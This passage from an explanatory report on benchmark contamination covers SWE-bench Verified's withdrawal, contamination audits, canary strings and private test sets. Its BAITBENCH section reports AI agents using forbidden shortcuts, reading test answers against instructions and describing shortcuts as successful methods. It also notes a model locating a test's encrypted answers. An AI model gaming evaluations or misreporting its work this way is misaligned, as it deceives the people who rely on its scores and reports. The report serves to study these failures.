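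| Model | Tasks | Score, not exposed | Score, exposed | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The gains are in percentage points, and all the 95% intervals exclude zero. The gains are small compared with the 75 points that perfect recall would have added, even though each answer appeared 64 times in the training data. Their size also depends on settings that Singh chose, including the strength of the adapters, and he trained each adapter only once. The table is good evidence that exposure caused the gains, but its figures can't be subtracted from a published score to correct for exposure.

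Rewording removed the gain in Schaeffer's experiment but not in Singh's. The results are compatible because the models had learned different things. Schaeffer's models had memorised a long text, and rewording removed the cue that led them to reproduce it. Singh's had learned a link between a code and a value, which stays the same however the surrounding question is worded. A real benchmark can contain both kinds of information, so a model that fails on a paraphrase may still retain some of what it learned from the test.

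### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved bug reports in 12 Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that tests that failed before the fix now pass, without breaking anything that worked. The model never sees these tests. Some of them turned out to reject correct solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed review.

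AI companies soon reported their scores on the benchmark whenever they launched a model. By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark, and on 23 February it reported two defects in the benchmark.

The first concerns the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found material faults in 59.4% of them:

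- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of implementation that a correct solution need not share. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair with a differently named function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
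- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because models struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives it as the share of all the benchmark's tasks. The faulty problems are still a serious limit. If no model could solve any of them honestly and all the other problems were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time.

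OpenAI also found contamination, which it first suspected when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that a parameter of that name was added in about version 4.1 of the software, information that appears in the project's release notes.

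The company then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the reference solution and up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three models reproduced parts of some problems. GPT-5.2 wrote an exact repair after a short hint from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its repair given only the problem's identifying number.

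The questioner had the answers and could have revealed some of them. OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this, and its staff read the examples it published. Those examples are convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI did not publish the proportion.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimated leakage by giving each model a problem's identifying number and a few facts from the bug report, then asking what it could recall. Every model showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled actual lines of the repair or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is the more reliable sign of memory, because the broader category includes naming the right file, which a model that knows the project well may guess. Earlier work described in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) found that models could name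 the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on material from outside it.

It is less clear how much this inflates scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the problems it judged contaminated and recalculated the ten best results, which fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, or about nine points on a score of 80%. The drop exceeded 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix and stayed below 10% on easier ones. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory for hard problems. That may be right, but the same drop in points is a larger percentage of a lower score, and removing problems can change the average difficulty of the rest.

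Faulty tests lower the score by rejecting correct work, while contamination raises it. Faulty tests also increase the advantage of contamination. A model that has to make up a function name will fail the `get_annotation` test however well it programs, while a model that has memorized the original repair will pass. OpenAI reported that, for this reason, models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

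OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The Decoder noted a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, but OpenAI also found contamination in its own models, and outside researchers have since reported leakage. Some developers kept the benchmark and tried to correct for contamination. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened it for signs of memorisation before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the suspect problems from its headline score.

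OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where the same questioning had produced fewer and milder cases of recall, none of them of a complete repair. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Automated checks flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. The faults included tests that were too strict, as before, and tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

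SWE-bench Pro also had the version-history leak that Shah and Kathrotia describe. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the benchmark's public software environments could still contain each project's later history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June because some models had copied repairs from that history. An organiser can close this leak by deleting the later history before the agent starts, which is easier than removing a repair from a model's weights.

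### How auditors look for contamination

An auditor with access to the training data can search it directly for test questions. The usual method is n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. With n = 8, the program breaks "A baker sells 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday" into six overlapping runs of eight words and looks for each one in the training text. A match shows where the item came from, so the developer can remove it from the training data.

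Choosing n is difficult because short runs also occur in unrelated text and long runs miss lightly edited copies. Braun notes that two well-known audits used different lengths and cleaned the text differently, so their results aren't comparable. At any useful length, the search misses reworded copies. "On Monday a bakery sold four dozen loaves, and on Tuesday half that number" poses the same problem without sharing a run of eight words. *Soft Contamination* proposes a small public model that would judge whether two items mean the same thing. That could catch more copies, but most companies don't release the training data it would need to search.

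Without the data, an auditor can examine how well the model predicts the test items. A language model assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For an item with tokens x₁ to x_T, the average loss is

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Membership inference methods test whether a text was in a model's training data. An unusually low loss on the text suggests that it was. A variant called Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in an item, on the reasoning that a text absent from the training data will contain at least a few words to which the model assigns low probability. These methods need token probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict or hide.

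A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the methods can distinguish such text from contaminated items. It uses the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Both models in a pair have 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, except that the makers added known numbers of copies of test items to one model's training data. The table shows results for Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K%. The figures give the probability that a contaminated item gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

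| Copies in the training data | WinoGrande | MMLU | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Heavy contamination is easy to detect, but a single copy of a test question is nearly undetectable. Even a comparison with a matching model trained without the test questions, which no outside auditor would have, gave only 0.53 to 0.56 for one copy.

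Some published detectors look better than this because of how their makers tested them. Braun explains that researchers often compare texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. The two sets differ in topic and vocabulary, so a program can tell them apart without consulting the model. A fair test needs items the model has seen and items it has not seen that no reader could distinguish by their text, and few benchmarks can supply them.

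The order of a benchmark's items offers stronger evidence. If the items are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published sequence more likely than a shuffled one. The auditor works as follows:

1. Join the items in their published order and record the probability that the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items many times and record the probability of each shuffled version.
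3. Count how often a shuffled version is at least as likely as the published one.

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. The auditor needs the token probabilities and the original order, but not the training data or a second set of questions. Braun regards this test as the most statistically careful of the methods that work without the training data. It can only detect training on the file as a whole. If the items appeared in the training data one at a time, in paraphrase or in a different layout, the test misses them because the model would not have learned the published order.

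*On The Fragility* tested ten detection methods and reports that reinforcement learning conceals contamination. This is probably because the model is rewarded for answers in its own words, so the published text need not become easier to predict. *Cross-Context Verification* tries to avoid relying on probabilities by running a model in separate sessions and checking whether it produces the same solution each time. But an uncontaminated model would also repeat its solution to an easy bug with one obvious repair.

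### Audits of closed models

Outsiders can usually observe only the text that a commercial model returns. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) devised an audit that needs only this text. They give the model the start of a document and check whether its next token matches the real one. Then they repeat the request with passages from similar documents placed before it. These passages tend to improve the prediction if the document is unfamiliar, but are more likely to worsen it if the model has memorised the document.

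The contamination score is the number of positions where the added passages turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, divided by the number where they change the outcome in either direction. In one document from a model's training data, the passages helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, giving a score of 0.85. In a similar document written after the model was trained, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1, giving 0.09. The outcome changes at only about a tenth of positions, so the researchers concentrate on tokens that the document shares with the added passages. They check 16 positions in each of 100 documents, which takes at most 3,200 requests.

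On 11 open models with known training data, the audit scored a seen collection of text higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time, compared with 56% to 73% for earlier methods that also use only the output. The unseen collections were all newer than the training data, so the result may partly reflect differences in content. Lau and colleagues argue that such differences are unlikely to explain why relevant passages would make predictions worse. Further training on worked answers or human preferences hardly weakened the signal, but the researchers didn't test the reinforcement learning that companies use for reasoning models.

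The audit did not work on the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as a chat assistant would, instead of continuing the document, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate text they had probably seen from text published in 2026. All five models scored no higher on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark that has been online for years, than on the new text. This result does not rule out that some of them had seen MMLU. When a model already predicts most of a text correctly, adding passages changes very few predictions, so the method has little to measure.

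The same caution applies to every negative result. If a test can't detect a single copy of an item in an open model's training data, it can't rule out a single copy in a closed model's. Methods that rely on the original wording don't test for paraphrases. Braun's own method, which looks for signs of familiarity in a model's internal activity, found nothing in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. *SWE Atlas* reports that leading models' solutions to its tasks shared little text with the human solutions, which is good evidence against word-for-word copying. But a model could remember how a repair works and write the code differently, and the paper acknowledges that it hasn't ruled out contamination.

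### Correcting a contaminated score

A developer that can't keep every test item out of the training data could try to estimate how much the contamination raised the benchmark score. Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant some test items in the training data, which they call spiking. The developer records which items it planted, how many copies it used and which comparable items it kept out. After training, it can use the suspicion scores of these known items to convert any other item's suspicion score into a probability of contamination.

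The correction also needs an estimate of whether the model would have answered each item correctly without having seen it. Wei and colleagues base this on how confident a different language model is in the right answer. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered item i correctly and 0 if it didn't, pᵢ the probability that the item was contaminated, and cᵢ the estimated chance of a correct answer without contamination. Then

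corrected score = (1/n) × sum over all items of [pᵢ × cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × yᵢ]

Suppose the model got an item right, the item has a 90% chance of being contaminated, and a clean model would have a 40% chance of answering it correctly. The item then counts for 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested the correction on simulated test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and used the clean Hubble model to find the true score. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

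| Contaminated items | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| random items, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| random items, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| random items, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| easy items only, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| hard items only, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when contamination is heavy and random. When the training data contains only one copy of each leaked question, the correction makes the score slightly less accurate, though the original error is small. It makes the score much less accurate when only easy questions leaked, because it subtracts points for questions the model would mostly have answered correctly anyway. Real leaks may well be uneven, since some questions are discussed online more than others, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which row of the table applied.

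A developer can plant items without giving up much of the benchmark, because ten known examples were enough to calibrate the probability of contamination, and passages from Wikipedia often worked in place of test items. Estimating how a clean model would have answered took several hundred clean items. A developer who has that many could instead score the model on them directly, which would give a wider margin of error but would not rely on the formula.

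All the planted items in these simulations were exact copies, so the results don't show whether the correction would work for paraphrases or for practice on similar tasks. The correction also requires the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can plant items before training and identify them afterwards.

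## Labels that ask for separation

Most developers prefer to keep test questions out of their training data, but they collect too much text to check each page's source by hand. Benchmark creators therefore label their data, and people who run AI agents label files and add rules to prompts. Each kind of label has a different reader and can get lost in a different way.

| Label | Who has to read it | What that reader has to do | How the label gets lost |
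|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | the developer's filtering script | delete every document that contains it | someone copies a question without the string |
| Licence or "do not train" notice | anyone who crawls, downloads or republishes the data | follow the terms | a copy appears on a site without the notice |
| File or split name | the programmer who writes the training script | load only the training files | someone merges, renames or converts the files |
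| Instruction in a prompt | the agent | leave the forbidden data alone | another agent gets the files but not the prompt |

### A canary string from insertion to recall

A canary string is a long random string that authors put in a dataset to make it recognisable. The practice began with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models that researchers published in 2022. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an undated blog post, both the tasks and any discussion of the benchmark were meant to contain one particular hexadecimal string, which developers would filter out of their training data. *BetterBench* (2024), which sets out best practices for benchmark makers, recommends putting such a string in the main evaluation code and in every public prompt and data file. It then passes through a training pipeline as follows:

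1. The authors generate the string and paste it into each file.
2. A crawler copies the files from the web along with everything else it finds.
3. Before training, the developer's script searches the collected text for the string and deletes every document that contains it.
4. After training, anyone can ask the model to write out the string.

The last step can reveal that the filter failed or that the developer never ran one. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model that produces the right one did not guess it. The tester only has to make sure that the model can't search the web, where the string is easy to find.

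The filter misses any question that no longer has the string next to it. The pipeline can cause this, for example by removing comments from files or cutting long documents into pieces before the filter runs. The developer also has to know which strings to look for. Many later benchmarks therefore included the BIG-bench string in their own longer strings, so that a filter for the best-known canary would remove their data too.

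### Models that reproduce the string

The earliest prominent failure became public in 2023, when OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The company did not evaluate the model on the benchmark as a result. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) points out that every BIG-bench file contained the canary string. It attributes the failure partly to the lack of enforcement, since the method works only if developers know about the string and choose to filter out files that contain it.

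*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists four later models that can also reproduce the string: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This is puzzling for the Anthropic models because, according to the post, the company's public statements often strongly imply that it filters for canaries. An exact search could miss a copy of the string with a space or line break in it, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that happened.

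Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably produces the string and infers that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. The result proves only that the model was trained on text containing the string. That text might have been a BIG-bench file, another benchmark that borrowed the string, or an article that displayed it as a precaution. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes that the string can appear in ordinary posts.

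A model that trained on the real files may still have learned the canary string much better than the tasks. The string is in every file, so a model that trains on the whole benchmark sees it many times but may see a particular question only once. An experiment on GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, fits this explanation. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short post that quotes the results, reports that the model could reproduce the canary but recalled large portions of the code for only four of the 19 tasks tested. The post concludes that language models do well on benchmarks because they trained on the test data. The model's recall of code from four tasks is good evidence that it saw some of the data, but the experiment did not measure how much this raised its score on any of them.

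A model's failure to produce the string is even weaker evidence. A developer might have deleted the string but kept the questions, or both might have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to reproduce them. The model might also have been trained later to refuse requests for the string.

Google chose not to filter for the canary. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a Google employee confirmed that the company searches for the benchmarks' text instead. The post calls this weaker than filtering for the canary, because Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought to include. The search might also miss a blog post in which a model works through benchmark problems, even if the blogger has added the canary. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini replies that searching for the questions is stronger, because it finds them whether or not the page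 has a canary.

Each method catches cases that the other misses. A search for known questions can find a forum where ornithologists, who would have no reason to include a canary string, discuss a benchmark question about hummingbirds. A search for the canary string can find a new benchmark that nobody at the company has heard of. This search takes almost no effort, and the developer would lose little useful text by deleting the pages it finds. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* recommends using both methods.

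### When a question travels without its label

Test questions can lose their labels when people reuse them, for example by copying a few into a tutorial, translating them or adding them to a larger collection. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that new benchmarks spread so quickly through code repositories, forums and derivative datasets that developers can't reliably exclude them from training data.

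*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that the model's training data contained 132 Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, as in "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall." The copies were in a different format from the test, so a filter that looked for the test's file name or layout would have missed them. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark text before training, but a bug in its filtering script left several benchmarks in, which shows that a developer can fail to comply with a label even when it is willing to.

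Test questions are sometimes based on text that predates them and never had a label. The GPT-3 paper gives the example of PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Its test set came out after OpenAI had assembled the training data, and its answers were hidden, but the training data included some of the web pages that people had used to write the questions. *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same problem with tests based on public code, scientific papers and university exams, and reports that some leakage is inevitable despite filtering.

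A licence can discourage people from making unlabelled copies. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends a "No Derivatives" licence, such as CC BY-ND 4.0, which allows people to share a dataset but not to distribute an altered version. It also recommends encrypting the test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it. An ordinary crawler then collects only unreadable text, while researchers can still open the archive and use the test. The licence is meant to stop them from posting the decrypted files.

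Encryption protects the test questions even from crawlers whose operators have never heard of the benchmark, but the licence protects them only if people read and respect it. If one user posts the decrypted questions, crawlers can collect them, and the benchmark's developers have to find the copy and get it removed. The paper also recommends that websites hosting datasets not display test data in their online viewers, and that researchers not print test questions in prompts or papers. *BetterBench* cites earlier work warning that compressing files without a password is not enough, because some crawlers unpack them automatically.

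Websites can also post a notice for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that the site's owner does not want them to visit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 states that the company's crawler follows standard practice on these files and does not access pages that require a password or a sign-in. If a crawler's operator ignores robots.txt, the crawler can still read the listed pages, but not pages behind a password. The file also covers only one site, so it has no effect on copies of the benchmark elsewhere, and authors who publish on someone else's platform may have no control over it.

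File and split names offer the least protection because they are easy to lose. A programmer who needs more examples might write a script that combines every CSV file in a folder, including `train.csv` and `test.csv`, into one table. Nothing in that table marks which rows came from the test set, so someone who follows every rule about test data could still train on it unknowingly.

### Instructions to an agent

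An instruction in a prompt at least reaches the agent it is meant for. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow such an instruction when a forbidden shortcut would raise their score. They gave seven agents a series of small prediction problems, each with a table of training examples, a table of public test examples, and a read-only program that scored the agent's predictions on the public test. The agent's job was to keep improving that score until its time ran out.

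The test table included the correct answers so that the scoring program could use them. Any agent could open the file and read them, but the instructions prohibited using them for training, prediction, tuning or validation. The researchers also planted one of three shortcuts in each problem:

- **Shared sources.** The examples come in groups, like repeated measurements from the same device. Each device has four examples in the training data and one in the public test. An agent can average a device's four known values instead of learning how the measurements relate to the value.
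- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test example has four almost identical copies in the training data, all with the same answer, so an agent can look the answer up.
- **No signal.** The answers are coin flips, and nobody can honestly expect to get more than 50% right. An agent can score higher only by fitting the particular answers in the public test.

The researchers scored each final submission again on hidden examples where the shortcut didn't work. The first two types of problem also contained a real pattern, so an agent could make progress honestly by learning it.

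Each agent completed 180 runs, covering the three types of problem at three sizes. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained a validity rule, under which a better score did not count if it appeared to depend on leakage, duplication, overlap between groups or any similar shortcut. An agent that suspected this had to drop the result and report the problem. Two language models then used each submission's code, run record, and public and hidden scores to judge whether it relied on a shortcut. The table shows the percentage that did.

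| Agent | Standard prompt | With validity rule | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | −5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | +8.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | +0.6 |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% | −6.2 |

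More than half of the fall came from GPT-5.4, and the other six agents improved by only about 3 points on average. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed changes clearly larger than chance. Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, so its low rate is not a sign of unusual honesty. In the runs where it recorded some, its rate was 46.8%.

Prasad and colleagues call all of these cases cheating, which is too harsh for the standard prompt. Averaging a device's known values uses only the training data, which the agent was free to use. It would even be good practice if the finished system were meant to predict values for the same devices. The goal in the standard prompt was the lowest error, with no mention of new devices, so an agent that took this shortcut did not break any instruction.

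The validity rule did forbid it, so the 54.0% is better evidence of disobedience. Even that figure includes some honest mistakes, because the judges also counted submissions that had no visible exploit in their code but did much worse on the hidden examples. An agent can produce such a submission without noticing the duplicates.

The agents' own reports show that many of them did notice. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of runs on the same problem, one with the rule and one without, in which the agent used a shortcut both times. With the rule in the prompt, agents described the shortcut as a successful method in 36.6% of cases and explicitly questioned its validity in another 26.5%. Without the rule, the figures were 55.5% and 9.7%. So the rule often changed how an agent described its solution without changing what it submitted.

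The experiment doesn't measure how often agents broke the older, simpler ban on using the test answers. On the problems with no signal, agents frequently read the answers and used them to compare models. The judges did not count this as shortcut use if the final submission didn't depend on the leak and scored close to chance on the hidden examples. The rate of shortcut use on these problems was only 16.3%, compared with 82.5% for shared sources and 72.5% for near-duplicates, but it understates how often agents ignored the ban.

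In another version, agents had to mark every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, explain why, and never keep one they had marked invalid. Agents used shortcuts in 56.3% of runs with this requirement and 55.6% without it, counting only runs with at least one recorded experiment. The comparison covered only four agents and 71 matched pairs, but it gives no evidence that a more elaborate instruction would have solved the problem.

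Prasad and colleagues found some evidence that a specific prohibition helps. In a preliminary test, agents had to train a small language model to do well on a programming benchmark. The usual prompt includes a rule against training on the test data. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with that prompt, but in four of five runs after the researchers removed that rule and three others. The runs also differed in their time limits and in the models trained, so the comparison is suggestive at best. An agent may find it easier to obey a ban on a specific action than a general rule that requires it to judge whether its own best result is legitimate.

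### The case for labels

Any benchmark can use labels, since adding a canary takes only a few minutes. The test data also stays public, so outsiders can check it for mistakes. Ding and colleagues could read the LiveMath questions, which is how they found the answer option that gave away many of them. A hidden benchmark may have the same kind of flaw for years if its owners don't notice it.

Labels also prevent accidental contamination, which is probably a large part of the problem. A developer who wants clean training data can delete a canary-marked file without knowing anything about the benchmark it belongs to. Without the mark, the developer needs a copy of every benchmark to search for, including the newest ones.

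A label that fails can still leave evidence. When a model reproduces a canary, outsiders learn something about its training data that they could hardly learn otherwise, and the developer has to explain it. A rule in a prompt can also leave evidence for a reviewer. The BAITBENCH agents questioned their own shortcuts nearly three times as often when the prompt included the validity rule, so their reports would have given a reader more warning, even though most of the submissions were no better.

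A protection is only a label if the test data is no longer separate once someone ignores it. A canary is one example, because the crawler already has the questions and only the developer's decision to filter keeps them out of training. An encrypted archive with a public password protects the test data from a crawler that collects whatever it finds, but not from a person or AI system willing to use the password. Prasad and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 as a case of a model locating a test's encrypted answers.

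Only a label protected the public test answers in BAITBENCH. The experimenters could have kept the answers on a server that returned scores, as Wen and colleagues did, so that no agent could read them, regardless of its prompt. A server would not have stopped an agent from averaging a device's four training values, because that shortcut didn't require the test answers. The hidden examples, which no agent received, exposed this shortcut. On the two types of problem with a real pattern to learn, every submission that the judges classed as a shortcut had a larger error on the hidden examples than on the public ones.

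## Keeping test data where the system cannot read it

A model has to read a question to answer it, so no benchmark can hide its questions completely. But the benchmark's owner can decide where the model reads them, what else the model can access there, and who keeps a copy afterwards. The table compares the main arrangements by what the test owner and the system's developer send each other.

| Method | What travels | Main cost | What can still leak |
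|---|---|---|---|
| Remote scoring | test inputs to the developer, predictions back | a scoring server | the inputs, and some information about the answers through scores |
| Private set sent to a company's servers | questions to the company, answers back | fees, and a contract with each company | the questions, if the company keeps them |
| Private set on the owner's machines | the developer's code or model to the owner | limited hardware, and developers who won't hand over a model | information in the scores |
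| Encrypted or trusted-hardware evaluation | the model and the test, both encrypted | complicated set-up and slower runs | information in the scores, and whatever a security flaw exposes |
| Newly written tasks | questions, after the model's training has ended | constant writing | the questions, for every later model |
| Encoded release | a model's internal record of each question | storage and translation errors | the questions, if someone can decode them |

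Remote scoring hides the test answers but not the inputs. Developers run their own system on the inputs and send its predictions to a server, as Wen and colleagues' agents did, so a company can take part without handing over its model. But a developer who has the inputs can pay people to label them, or ask a stronger model, and then train on the result. Getting labels is easy for a thousand photographs of animals but very expensive for a thousand research problems. The benchmark's owner also has to limit how much developers can learn from their scores, for example by capping submissions.

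### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle. Its paper on the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

A commercial model runs on its company's servers, so the ARC Prize Foundation has to send every semi-private task there in readable form. The foundation's testing policy requires companies to retain none of this data. Its testers leave web search off because a model could include a task in a search query. Under the policy, the tasks are called "semi-private" because some may still leak over time. A company's promise to delete the tasks is a form of labelled separation, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company has honoured it.

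When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on those terms. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for the model on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not on ARC-AGI-3, and does not explain how the two sides settled their disagreement over data retention.

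The owner of a private set can also expose it by mistake. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) has 10 public problems and about 50 private ones. Its makers say OpenAI trains on conversations from its chat interface but not on API requests, so they mostly tested its models through the API. Early in the project, however, they had run some of the problems in the chat interface.

For the fully private set, competition entrants submit a program, which the organisers run on machines without internet access. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a related benchmark, uses the same arrangement because a submitter's machine could store any task it received. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), an ARC-AGI-2 entry has 12 hours to solve 120 tasks on an ordinary processor or four L4 graphics chips. The largest commercial models can't compete under these conditions, and their owners wouldn't submit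 them anyway. The most secure set therefore measures small systems, while the leading commercial models are scored on the less secure one.

Scores can leak information about even the fully private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the organisers used the same 100 private tasks in competitions from 2020 to 2024, and that entrants may have received about 10,000 scores on them.

### Secret tasks in a familiar style

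A private puzzle tests less than its owner intended if the model has already practised on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process.

The foundation believes that something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. Its main example is the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. But the public tasks have been online since 2019, so the example doesn't show that any private task had leaked or that Google had generated practice puzzles.

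The private games in ARC-AGI-3 share few mechanics with the public ones. Scores still rose quickly. The best model at the March 2026 release scored 0.5%, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. These scores may not be directly comparable, because ARC Prize now also reports results from a harness that uses the model provider's own tools for managing long contexts.

Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that independent tests suggested narrower gains. It considered targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, but Anthropic had not explained the improvement.

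ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model should have an advantage there. If that advantage shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the advantage also shrinks when a model approaches 100% on both sets, and interpreting it requires knowing which set is harder. The foundation's documents are inconsistent about this for ARC-AGI-3. The paper calls the public games materially easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

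*Continual-ARC* selected a subset of its candidate private tasks that matched the public tasks in difficulty, because the full set of candidates was 3.7 to 5.6 points easier for GPT-6 Luna. It also ran each candidate's solution program on all 1,920 public tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and dropped six candidates whose program solved at least one of them.

### Tasks written after training

A model can't have trained on questions written after its training data was collected. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems along with their publication dates, so evaluators can test each model on only the problems published after its training data ends. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe AntiLeakBench, which automatically generates questions about facts that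 have changed since a model was trained.

This approach needs no secrecy during the test, but each set of questions stays fresh only briefly because the next model may be trained on it after publication. The owner has to keep writing questions, and results become harder to compare over time because a model tested in March and one tested in September answer different questions. Rerunning the older model on the September questions solves this problem if that model is still available.

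A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a question is new. A contest organiser may reuse an old idea, and developers may continue training a model after the cutoff they announced. For an agent that rewrites its own harness, the relevant date is the end of the improvement loop, because the harness can hold answers too.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

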